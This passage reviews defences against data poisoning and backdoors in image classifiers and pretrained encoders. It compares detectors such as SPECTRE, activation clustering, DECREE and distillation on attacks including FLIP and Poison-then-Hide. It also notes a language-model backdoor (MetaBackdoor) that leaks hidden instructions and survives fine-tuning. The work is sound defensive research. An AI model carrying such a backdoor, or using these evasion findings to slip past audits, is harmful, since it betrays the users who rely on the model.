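Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for a separate group of images instead of a direction in which the data is stretched. In one of their tests, the poisoned images are stop signs with a sticker, labelled "speed limit". The trained network puts these in the same class as real speed-limit signs, but the two groups produce different outputs in its last hidden layer. The method collects these outputs for one class at a time, reduces them to a few dimensions, and splits them into two clusters with the k-means algorithm.

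K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Bryant Chen and colleagues suggest several checks:

- **Size.** Clean classes split into roughly equal halves in their experiments, while poison formed a small cluster of its own. A cluster is suspect if it is no larger than the share of the class an attacker could have poisoned.
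- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. They suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the cluster's images. If more of them go to some other class than to their labelled one, the cluster is probably poison. This costs another training run but also shows which class the images came from.

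Clustering is less reliable when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10, where poisoned and clean features do not separate well. Tran and colleagues did measure a clear stretch in the features with such triggers, but needed 500 poisoned images to plant the backdoor.

### Deep k-NN and SPECTRE

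Deep k-NN compares each image's label with the most common label among its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space, and deletes the image if they differ. SimiFeat-V, an audit for accidental errors, uses nearly the same rule, but Deep k-NN was designed for clean-label poisoning, in which an attacker might alter a photograph of a dog so that its features resemble those of cats. The label "dog" is still correct, but its neighbours are cats. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports that, with a suitable $k$, the rule found almost all the poison from two such attacks and deleted few clean images.

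SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues introduced in 2021, refines spectral signatures. For each class, it estimates the average and covariance of the features using methods that limit the influence of outliers. It then whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction according to the estimated covariance. Finally, it scores each image by how far it lies along the directions in which the features still vary most, and deletes the highest-scoring images.

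An invented example shows why whitening helps. Suppose the clean images of a class have a variance of 100 along one direction, perhaps the size of the animal in the frame, and a variance of 1 along another. If 2% of the images are poison and lie 6 units away along the second direction, the variance there rises only to about 1.7. Spectral signatures would use the first direction, because it has the most variance, and miss the poison. After whitening, the clean images have a variance of 1 in both directions, so the poisoned direction has the most variance.

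The covariance estimate has to exclude the poison's influence. Otherwise, whitening gives the poisoned direction the same variance as every other direction, and a search for the direction with the most variance picks one at random. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs cases in which the filter fails to reduce the share of poison if the defender omits whitening or uses an ordinary covariance estimate.

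All four detectors rely on the poison staying separable in the features of a network trained to fit it, which it often does. Abbasi and colleagues judge spectral and activation filters effective against many attacks that combine a patch with a wrong label. FLIP, the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, is a harder test because its training images contain no trigger and the features of the flipped images drift into the target class during training.

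### The same detectors on different features

If a detector fails against FLIP, either its rule or the features it reads could be at fault. Dey and Islam separated the two in an October 2026 preprint by keeping the flipped labels and the detectors fixed and changing only the features. They used 1,500 FLIP labels on CIFAR-10 and compared features from four networks:

- a ResNet-32 trained on the flipped labels
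- the same architecture trained on the correct labels
- a small and a large version of DINOv2, Meta's encoder trained without labels, both kept frozen.

One of their detectors is a neighbour test based on Deep k-NN. It scores an image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. Another detector compares the image with each class's average features, which Dey and Islam call its prototype. With $f_i$ for the image's features, $\mu_c$ for the prototype of class $c$ and $y_i$ for the given label, the score is

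$$p_i = \max_c\, f_i\cdot\mu_c - f_i\cdot\mu_{y_i}.$$

The score is zero if the image fits its labelled class best, and positive if it fits another class better. Images with flipped labels distort the prototype of the class they were moved into, so a trimmed version drops the 20% of images in each class that are farthest from the prototype and recomputes the average.

For dogs relabelled as cats, the neighbour test had an AUROC of 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, barely better than chance. The same test reached 0.967 on features from the small DINOv2 encoder and 0.995 on features from the network trained with correct labels. The table gives AUPRC instead, where a random ranking would score 0.03.

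| Flipped labels | Detector | Poisoned network | Correctly trained network | DINOv2, small | DINOv2, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck to deer | neighbour test | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| truck to deer | trimmed prototypes | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| dog to cat | neighbour test | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| dog to cat | trimmed prototypes | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The detectors fail on the poisoned network because it has fitted the wrong labels. The control network, trained on the correct labels, has the same architecture, images and number of features, and it does better than DINOv2. The failure therefore can't be explained by features learned from class labels being worse than DINOv2's for finding errors, or by 64 numbers per image being too few. The control is not itself a defence, since anyone with the correct labels would not need to look for wrong ones.

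The poisoned network's loss is slightly better than its features for finding flipped labels. On the dog-to-cat flips, ranking images by loss gave an AUPRC of 0.10, compared with 0.05 for the neighbour test. But catching 90% of the flips this way would mean deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images. Dey and Islam report the loss only for a fully trained network, not after the first few epochs, when it is best at detecting accidental errors.

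### Why detectors that ignore labels gain nothing

Spectral signatures and activation clustering use labels only to divide the images into classes. They then look for unusual structure within each class, without checking whether an image fits its label. Dey and Islam found that such detectors did not benefit from the frozen encoder. Among images labelled "cat", activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's.

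Their explanation is that the poisoned network has learned the trigger and so creates the structure these detectors rely on. However, no training image in FLIP contains the trigger, so a simpler explanation may be that the network places the flipped dogs close together within the cat class. Most of a flipped dog's neighbours would then also be labelled "cat", so the neighbour test would miss it, but the dogs would still form a group that clustering can find. DINOv2 has not fitted the labels, so nothing in its training would lead it to form that group.

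On DINOv2's features, k-means split the images labelled "cat" almost in half, 47.7% to 52.3%. Activation clustering flags the smaller cluster as suspect, but most of the dogs relabelled "cat" were probably in the larger one, because the AUROC was 0.122, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Reversing the ranking would give 0.878, so the split does carry information about the poison, contrary to Dey and Islam's conclusion. The method still fails, because a defender would not know to reverse the rule.

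### Attack success after retraining

Finding flipped labels is useful only if the model trained on the remaining data is safer. Dey and Islam therefore deleted the flagged images and retrained the ResNet-32 from scratch. The table shows averages over three training runs, with trimmed prototypes computed on the small DINOv2 encoder.

| Flipped labels | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
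|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck to deer | none | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 0.97 |
| truck to deer | trimmed prototypes | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.20 |
| dog to cat | none | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| dog to cat | trimmed prototypes | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

On the truck-to-deer flips, both defences remove the backdoor, but the prototype audit deletes less than a third as many images as the other defence and recovers most of the lost accuracy. A network trained on the correct labels reaches 92.6% accuracy. On the dog-to-cat flips, neither defence fully removes the backdoor. About 6 points of the remaining success rate would exist without an attack, because a clean network also mistakes some dog images containing the trigger for cats.

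SPECTRE seems to have had a fair test, because the results here are close to those of Jha and colleagues, who recommend it against FLIP and report 91.5% clean accuracy and 1.7% attack success on the truck-to-deer flips. SPECTRE did much worse in an earlier attempt by Dey and Islam, who ranked all images in one list even though its scores are comparable only within a class. Deleting 2,728 images from that list caught 23% of the dog-to-cat flips, whereas deleting the same number from the cat class caught 81%. Dey and Islam therefore deleted the top 20% of every class.

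To decide how many images the prototype audit should delete, Dey and Islam counted the images for which most neighbours had a different label. They then deleted that many images from the top of the prototype ranking. A defender could apply this rule without knowing how many labels are wrong.

The remaining attack success seems to depend on whether the two classes overlap. In DINOv2's features, no truck has deer as at least half of its neighbours, but 265 of the 5,000 dogs have cats as at least half of theirs. Relabelling those dogs as cats creates little visible conflict. Two other pairs, cats relabelled as dogs and cars relabelled as trucks, have 82 and 72 such images, and the audit left about the same attack success on both, 24 to 25%. The number of overlapping images therefore doesn't predict how much of an attack will survive. That number is zero for 29 of the 90 possible pairs, but Dey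 and Islam retrained networks for only one of these, trucks relabelled as deer, so the evidence for complete removal comes from that pair alone.

### Clean images and computing time

Of the 2,981 images deleted in the truck-to-deer test, at least 1,481 had correct labels, because only 1,500 labels had been flipped. SPECTRE deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images. Dey and Islam also compared how many correctly labelled images each detector would delete if it removed just enough images to catch 90% of the flipped labels.

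| Detector | Correct labels lost, truck to deer | Correct labels lost, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prototypes on DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | misses the 90% target |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | misses the 90% target |

SPECTRE and spectral signatures did not reach the target on the dog-to-cat flips, even when they could delete half of every class. The figure of 69 is the study's most impressive, but no defender could rely on it, because stopping at exactly 90% requires knowing which labels are wrong.

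Many of SPECTRE's false positives arise because it has to search without the target class. When Dey and Islam gave it that class, it found 83% of the dog-to-cat flips while flagging 1,739 correctly labelled images, about as efficient as the prototype audit. A defender with independent evidence about the target class, such as a complaint about a particular error, would therefore have less reason to prefer the frozen encoder.

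The prototype audit also needs less computing than SPECTRE. Running the small DINOv2 encoder over all 50,000 images took 278 seconds, about 8% of the time needed to train the ResNet-32, and scoring the labels took less than a tenth of a second. The whole process, including the final training run, used 1.08 times as much computing as training once. SPECTRE used 2.00 times as much, because it needs a network trained on the poisoned data before it can score anything.

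These ratios come from one shared computing cluster and exclude the pre-training of DINOv2, which Meta has already done. They also depend on model size. An encoder pass that adds 8% to training a ResNet-32 would add much less to training a large network. For someone who discovers the problem after training, the first run is already done, and the remaining computation is nearly the same for both methods.

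### When a better detection score gives a worse model

Papers usually compare label audits by AUROC. To test whether AUROC predicts how well a detector protects the model, Dey and Islam used each detector to delete the same number of images, then retrained the network. All three detectors below use DINOv2's features. Dey and Islam ran confident learning on out-of-sample predictions, as the method requires.

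| Detector | Dog to cat: AUROC | Dog to cat: AUPRC | Dog to cat: attack success | Truck to deer: AUPRC | Truck to deer: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6 | 0.614 | 8.6 |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3 | 0.584 | 51.3 |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7 | 0.976 | 0.2 |

On the dog-to-cat flips, trimmed prototypes have the lowest AUROC but give by far the best protection. AUROC is misleading here because it measures the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only the top 5 or 6%. A flipped label ranked 4,000th is still above at least 92% of the correct ones, so it hardly lowers the AUROC, but it stays in the training set if the defender deletes only the top 2,728 images.

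AUPRC correctly ranks trimmed prototypes first on both sets of flips. On the truck-to-deer flips, the other two detectors have similar AUPRCs but attack success rates of 8.6% and 51.3%, so AUPRC doesn't explain the difference between them.

This gap may arise because FLIP's success rate rises steeply with the number of flips, from 12.4% at 150 flips to 54.9% at 300. The neighbour test missed about 130 of the 1,500 flips. If confident learning missed about 300, the expected success rates would be close to those that Dey and Islam measured. In that case, finding 80% of the flips instead of 91% would let the attack succeed about half the time instead of rarely. The comparison is approximate because Jha and colleagues kept the flips they expected to be most effective, and those that survive an audit may be weaker or stronger.

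Dey and Islam give other examples of a higher detection score leading to a worse model, but the evidence for them is weaker. On the dog-to-cat flips, trimming the prototypes raised AUPRC from 0.673 to 0.727 and attack success from 23.0% to 25.7%. Repeated training runs of the trimmed version varied by about 2.5 points, so the 2.7-point rise in attack success could be due to chance.

They recommend judging a defence by the retrained model rather than by its detection score. This is good advice for researchers, who plant the backdoor themselves and can test whether it survives. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and clean accuracy is a poor substitute. On the truck-to-deer flips, the model retrained on data cleaned with confident learning had a clean accuracy of 91.5%, only 0.8 points below the one retrained after cleaning with trimmed prototypes, but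 it still had a working backdoor.

### When catching more flips does not help

Dey and Islam report that beyond a certain point, catching more flipped labels no longer reduces attack success. In one dog-to-cat comparison, the attack success rate was 22.2% after an audit that caught 45% of the flips and 24.2% after one that caught 28%. Three training runs were not enough to distinguish the two results. Each audit lowered attack success by only 4 or 5 percentage points compared with deleting nothing.

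They call this saturation and treat it as a limit on any defence that works by deleting data. But both audits missed more than half of the flips, so the result doesn't show what happens when a defender catches nearly all of them. FLIP's original results suggest a threshold instead, since attack success hardly changed between 1,500 and 1,000 flips but fell steeply below 500. Removing only some of the flips may therefore achieve little until few remain.

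In this comparison, the attacker knew which audit the defender would use. The ranking of the audits reversed under these conditions, and trimmed prototypes lost the advantage they had against ordinary FLIP. Revealing which audit is used could therefore make it less effective, and Dey and Islam do not claim that any of their audits withstands an informed attacker.

### An encoder that already knows the images

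The study covers one dataset, one network architecture, one trigger that worked reliably, and one number of label flips. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour classifier on its features correctly classifies 96.3% of the images, presumably because DINOv2's pre-training data included many similar pictures. The encoder never used the poisoned labels, but its features already contained most of the information needed to correct them.

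Dey and Islam acknowledge that this may not carry over to medical scans, satellite pictures or industrial inspection. There is reason to doubt that it would, because detectors based on pre-trained encoders found accidental label errors well in everyday pictures but poorly in pictures of skin lesions. The preprint lists no peer-reviewed venue. Dey and Islam also tested each network only on the task with the poisoned labels, so their results don't show whether the cleaned network's encoder would be safe to reuse for another task.

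### Starting from a few verified examples

A defender who has already confirmed some poisoned images can search for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, a workshop paper, assume that an expert has checked 22 CIFAR-10 images, made up of two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. Every other training image $i$ gets the score

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

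where $j$ runs over the checked images, $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two images' features, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The method deletes images that score 0.5 or more. A high $\tau$ makes the closest matches dominate. If $\tau$ is 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones scores 0.57, although the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one.

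The features come from an encoder trained on the labeled images of CIFAR-100, so the poisoned labels in CIFAR-10 cannot affect them. Dey and Islam take the same precaution with DINOv2, which was trained without labels.

Han and colleagues tested the method on clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images have correct labels. In three attacks designed to make the network misclassify one chosen image, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and deleted between 770 and 1,000 images in total. No more than one attack in 20 succeeded in any setting. The success rates of four clean-label backdoor attacks fell from about 90–94% to between 13% and 46%.

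Deleting images may not explain all of the drop in the success of gradient matching, one of the three single-image attacks. In one setting, Deep k-NN found only 19 of the 500 poisoned images, but attack success still fell from 75% to 10%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, although Deep k-NN had deleted only about 205 of the 50,000 images. Deleting so few images should not lower accuracy by 5 points, so the networks trained after a defence probably used a different training recipe from the undefended ones. That difference alone could have weakened the attack.

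Finding the first poisoned examples takes the most effort in this method. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with correct labels. The method also needs clean examples from every class. It deleted about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues chose two examples per class, but roughly 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the examples at random.

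Flipped labels are easier for a person to confirm, because anyone can see that a photograph of a truck shouldn't be labelled "deer". But the formula for $\hat{g}_i$ uses only the image, not its label. Two nearly identical photographs of trucks, one labelled "truck" and the other "deer", would get nearly the same score, so the method would keep both or delete both. It would need to take the label into account to detect an attack like FLIP.

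### Poisoned captions

Captions have no fixed classes, so a defender can't compute a prototype for each label, but the idea of using features that the poison has not shaped can still apply. According to Dey and Islam, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang et al., 2025) uses reasoning similar to theirs to find backdoors in image-caption data like CLIP's.

In the attack by Zhang and colleagues on image-text training, half of the 500 poisoned pairs have correct captions, so they should pass a check that image and caption match. To stop the attack, a caption audit should only need to find and remove the 250 pairs that contain the trigger, because the trigger doesn't appear in the rest.

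An encoder trained on other data might detect that these 250 images don't match their captions. But it would also flag vague captions, and deleting the worst-matching 5% of the 500,000 pairs would remove 25,000 pairs, at most 250 of which carry the trigger.

### Training against flipped labels

Defenders can also try to make a classifier less sensitive to wrong labels without identifying them. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, do this by flipping labels themselves during training. Their method, FLORAL, uses a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary depends mainly on a limited number of training examples. With labels $y_j$ of +1 or −1, it classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

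$$\sum_j \lambda_j\, y_j\, k(x, x_j) + b,$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs and $\lambda_j$ is the influence of training example $j$. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Rank the training examples by $\lambda_j$ and take the most influential ones.
2. Flip the labels of a few of these, chosen at random.
3. Adjust the values of $\lambda_j$ by one small step to fit the altered labels, keeping them within the limits that an SVM requires.

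Over many rounds, the boundary should depend less on any single label. Bal and colleagues argue that this helps whether the original labels are clean or already poisoned. They report that FLORAL stays more accurate than other robust methods, and than RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same labels, as the number of adversarial flips rises. They also prove that training converges to a stable solution if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. The proof does not establish a limit on how much an attacker can reduce accuracy.

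FLORAL addresses attacks that lower overall accuracy, so these results don't show whether it would stop a backdoor attack such as FLIP. It also adjusts only the SVM classifier, so it can't undo changes to the features if they come from an encoder trained on flipped labels.

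## What can be done with only the encoder, and not its training data?

Someone who has only the encoder can sometimes detect a backdoor in it, but can't tell how much accidental label noise was in its training data. They can try to reduce the effects of both. If they can download the weights, they can compute gradients, search for triggers and retrain the model. If they can only call the encoder through an interface, they receive just feature vectors, so they can only check their inputs or train another model on those vectors.

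A backdoor links one pattern to one place in feature space, and a search can look for that link. Accidental noise instead shifts all the features slightly, which the singular value measures can't detect without a clean copy of the encoder for comparison. The remaining option is to adapt the features and see whether accuracy improves.

### Reshaping the features with NMTune

NMTune (Noisy Model Tuning), the method of Chen and colleagues, places a small two-layer network between the fixed encoder and the new classifier. Let $F$ be the matrix of the encoder's features for the downstream training images and $Z$ the small network's output. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus 0.01 times the sum of three penalties:

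$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \left\lVert \frac{F}{\lVert F\rVert_2} - \frac{Z}{\lVert Z\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{COV}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i\neq j}[C(Z)]_{ij}^2, \qquad L_{\text{SVD}} = -\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The first penalty keeps the new features close to the original ones, so that training on a small dataset does not discard what the encoder learned. The second shrinks the off-diagonal entries of $C(Z)$, the covariance matrix of the $D$ new features, so that different features are less likely to carry the same information. The third is lower when the leading singular value $\sigma_1$, which pre-training noise weakens, has a larger share of the total.

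The second and third penalties partly conflict. The third is −0.6 for singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and −0.4 for 4, 3, 2 and 1, so minimising it favours the first list. But the first list has the lower singular value entropy, which the second penalty is meant to raise. The network could also lower the third penalty by adding the same large vector to every image's features, though the first penalty limits this. The added vector would leave the covariances unchanged and give the classifier no new information.

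The table shows average accuracy for three public image encoders and for text-ada-002, a language model that Chen and colleagues could access only through OpenAI's interface. The "network alone" column gives results for the same small network without the penalties.

| Encoder | Pre-training data | Test | Linear probe | Network alone | NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | LAION-2B | in-domain | 86.85 | 87.23 | 88.57 |
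| | | out-of-domain | 66.89 | 69.50 | 70.47 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet-21K | in-domain | 81.91 | 82.51 | 84.16 |
| | | out-of-domain | 50.88 | 51.21 | 52.35 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | JFT-300M | in-domain | 76.72 | 76.87 | 77.63 |
| | | out-of-domain | 44.13 | 45.95 | 46.84 |
| text-ada-002 | not public | in-domain | 56.96 | 63.89 | 65.99 |
| | | out-of-domain | 44.06 | 51.30 | 53.48 |

For ViT-L, the extra network alone accounts for 2.6 of the 3.6 points gained out-of-domain, but only 0.4 of the 1.7 points gained in-domain. Across the five image encoders that Chen and colleagues tested, the penalties add 0.7 to 1.9 points. Training on all 14 in-domain image tasks took 8.2 GPU hours with the penalties, 8.0 without them and 5.0 for a linear probe.

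NMTune doesn't help on every dataset. On Caltech101, which has 102 classes but only 3,060 training images, the linear probe beat NMTune for four of the five encoders. Chen and colleagues suspect that the third penalty should strengthen several leading directions instead of one. A simpler explanation is that the extra network overfits such a small dataset. The results without penalties support this, since that network did worse than NMTune with all five encoders.

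Users who have the weights can apply the same penalties during LoRA fine-tuning, without the extra network. In the extended study, Chen and colleagues report that this also raised accuracy and narrowed the differences between clean and noisy encoders.

### Does NMTune remove the noise?

Nobody knows the noise rates of the public encoders, so these gains don't show that NMTune removes the effect of wrong labels. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 encoders with known amounts of added noise, which allow a better test. If the penalties repaired the damage from noise, a noisy encoder should gain more from them than a clean one. The table gives average in-domain accuracy, with the extra network used in every case.

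| Pre-training labels | Added noise | Without penalties | With penalties | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 0% | 73.96 | 75.06 | 1.10 |
| | 5% | 73.97 | 74.87 | 0.90 |
| | 10% | 73.13 | 74.27 | 1.14 |
| Captions | 0% | 66.11 | 67.34 | 1.23 |
| | 5% | 66.19 | 67.44 | 1.25 |
| | 10% | 65.93 | 66.95 | 1.02 |

The clean encoders gain about as much as the noisy ones. With class names, the gap between the clean encoder and the one with 10% noise shrinks only from 0.83 to 0.79 points. With captions, it grows from 0.18 to 0.39. The penalties therefore seem to improve features whether or not the labels were noisy.

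Chen and colleagues argue that NMTune corrects the effect of noise, citing as evidence that the clean encoder again outperforms the one trained with 5% noise. In these figures, the clean encoder leads by 0.19 points with class names and trails by 0.10 with captions, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. They also report that the out-of-domain gap between the two encoders narrowed, especially with captions. This is better evidence that NMTune corrects the effect of noise, but they show it only in charts.

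Results for each penalty alone also fit poorly with the theory behind the penalties. With class names, strengthening the leading direction alone lowered the clean encoder's in-domain accuracy from 73.96% to 72.21%, while decorrelating the features alone raised it to 74.41%. This doesn't refute the theory, because the leading direction is supposed to matter mainly out-of-domain and these tests cover only in-domain tasks.

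NMTune raises accuracy, so a user can still adopt it unless the downstream dataset itself has many wrong labels. At downstream noise rates of about 40% and above, NMTune did worse than a linear probe, presumably because its extra network has more capacity to fit the errors.

### Searching an encoder for a trigger

A defender can train a classifier on a suspect encoder and scan it for backdoors with an existing tool, but the scan can miss a backdoor unless the defender guesses which task the attacker had in mind. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The researchers backdoored an encoder so that it gave images containing the trigger the features of a house-number picture showing a one. They then built three classifiers on the encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and reports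 an anomaly index. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor. The index was 2.18 for the house-number classifier, but only 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects and 1.49 for one of traffic signs.

DECREE, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, searches the encoder itself. It relies on how similar a backdoored encoder makes all triggered images. In a test with 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine similarity of their features was 0.22 on a clean encoder, and adding the trigger raised it only to 0.29. On a backdoored encoder it rose from 0.24 to 0.99. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE looks for any small pattern with this effect:

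1. Start with a random pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, whose entries between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel. An image $x$ becomes $(1-m)\,x + m\,t$.
2. Apply the pattern to a batch of unlabelled images and compute the average cosine similarity between their features.
3. Adjust $m$ and $t$ by gradient descent to make the total size of the mask, $\lVert m\rVert_1$, as small as possible while keeping the similarity above a high threshold.
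4. Flag the encoder if the final mask is unusually small for the size of the image.

The published equations define $m$ as the part of the image that remains, but minimising $m$ would favour the largest pattern. Any encoder gives all images identical features once the pattern covers them completely, so only the pattern's size is evidence.

The search requires the encoder's weights and some unlabelled images, but no labels, downstream task or knowledge of the target. Feng and colleagues tested it on 444 encoders, including versions of OpenAI's CLIP, and report high accuracy even without images from the pre-training set. Another approach is to train a second model to tell backdoored encoders from clean ones. Feng and colleagues say that one such method needs 2,048 encoders of each kind, and that making one backdoored encoder takes 48 hours. Making all the backdoored encoders on a single machine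 would therefore take about 11 years.

DECREE assumes a fixed trigger pattern that works on almost any image, so it should miss an attack like PoisonedEncoder, which targets particular pictures and has no trigger. Abbasi and colleagues note that encoder scanners' results can depend on the layer and distance measure used, and that an attacker can design poison whose features resemble clean ones.

### Checking each input instead

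Someone who uses the encoder through an interface can't compute the gradients for this search, but can examine the images they send. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) masks more and more of an image and records its features at each step. If the image contains a trigger, the encoder's attention concentrates on it at first. Once the mask hides the trigger, the features should jump to those of the rest of the picture. The method flags an image if its sequence of features forms more than one cluster.

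BackdoorIDS needs no retraining, and Huang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier defences across several attacks and types of encoder. But it leaves the backdoor in place, so the user has to check every image for as long as the system runs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, note that checks at the time of use can multiply the computation required by up to a hundred. Masking also requires several passes through the encoder per image, which adds expense if the provider charges for each call.

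### Testing a classifier for a hidden class

A latent-class attack, in which a known class also includes images of an undeclared one, has no trigger to reconstruct. Yang and colleagues propose searching for an input that the network confidently assigns to one of the known classes even though its features don't resemble any of them.

The defender starts with 30 clean images of each known class. For each class, the method learns which features the classifier needs to recognise it and averages them into a centre $\mu_k$. It then searches for an input $z$ that minimises

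$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\cos(h(z),\mu_k)\bigr) + \beta\,H(z),$$

where $h(z)$ is the input's feature vector, $K$ the number of known classes and $H(z)$ the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the classifier is confident. The search runs from 64 random starting points. The method flags the network if any confident result has a first term below a threshold, and names the predicted class as the attacker's target.

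Yang and colleagues tested this on 90 attacked and 10 clean classifiers for each of two datasets. The AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on ten classes of Tiny-ImageNet. The backdoor detector Neural Cleanse scored 0.60 and 0.36, and another, MMBD, scored 0.58 and 0.60. A detection counts only if the method also names the right target class, so a detector that guessed at random among nine classes would score about 0.06, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary AUROC. Even 0.36 is therefore better than chance.

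Each dataset has only ten clean classifiers, so the false-alarm rate changes in steps of 10 percentage points, which makes the scores imprecise. The test also needs a trained classifier, because it looks for confident predictions. Someone who downloads a complete classifier could run the test before discarding the head, but someone who downloads only an encoder could not. A new head trained on clean data would not contain the attacker's link between the hidden class and the target.

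### Does ordinary fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

Fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, but users can't rely on it. It works best against the Latent Backdoor Attack, which is designed for users who leave part of the encoder unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when all layers were fine-tuned.

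Other backdoors survive fine-tuning. In *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoored encoders on a small clean dataset, but the backdoor remained and accuracy fell. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the encoder forgetting what it had learned while adapting to few images. The backdoor probably survives because clean images contain no trigger, so fine-tuning on them does not directly penalise the encoder's response to it.

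A backdoor in a language model can also survive fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted one that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions when the input meets a length condition. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a fine-tuned model without the backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

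Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. Jin and colleagues built encoders whose backdoor stays dormant until the user fine-tunes all the weights on clean data. The table shows two of their tests with a ResNet-50, in which the user's images came from a different source than the attacker's. The strict rate counts only images from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class with the trigger but not without it.

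| Task | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Poison-then-Hide | 89.0 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| | Latent Backdoor | 87.8 | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| Tissue images | Poison-then-Hide | 88.0 | 91.9 | 71.8 |
| | Latent Backdoor | 83.3 | 57.0 | 1.9 |

The usual rate can be misleading when there are only two classes. In the last row, a failed attack appears to succeed 57% of the time because many of the tissue images already belong to the attacker's class, "no tumour". The dormant backdoor works on both tasks even by the strict measure.

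The attacker needs to anticipate the kind of task and the target class, and to collect some similar images. Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack carries over to unrelated tasks. The attack is therefore more dangerous for an encoder marketed for a known use, such as reading medical scans, than for a general-purpose one.

Six of the seven defences tested, including DECREE and Neural Cleanse, either failed to eliminate the attack reliably or did so only with a large loss of accuracy. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected and repaired the backdoor but works only on CLIP models. DECREE's failure is unsurprising, since it searches for an effect that the attacker has suppressed until fine-tuning. A clean scan of a downloaded encoder is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuned model will be safe.

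### Distilling a clean encoder

A defender can leave the suspect encoder unchanged and distil it into a second encoder. If this student encoder trains only on clean images, it should learn the useful features without the backdoor.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, compared several versions of this idea against two attacks, BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor, on four image datasets. Distillation reduced the average attack success rate from 80.87% to 27.51%, and clean accuracy fell by 6.35%. The defender needs a small set of clean images, and the choice of student determines much of the result:

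- A copy of the poisoned encoder keeps its accuracy but also its backdoor.
- An encoder with random weights inherits no backdoor but learns weak features from so few images.
- An encoder that has first trained on the clean images by itself gave the best compromise.

The best results also came from fine-tuning the teacher on clean images first and from using a loss that compares attention maps, which show where in an image a layer responds most strongly.

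A remaining success rate of 27.51% is too high for most uses, but some of it may not come from the backdoor. One of the four datasets contains house numbers, which classifiers in the BadEncoder experiments often assigned to the target class even with clean encoders. Without the rate for clean encoders on the same tasks, the average doesn't show how much of the backdoor remained after distillation.

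Han, Sun and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the distillation study, judge that it did not combine security with good accuracy. Their method, MIMIC, starts from a student with random weights and tries to make up for the lost accuracy by choosing what to copy. It estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the encoder's final features,

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z),$$

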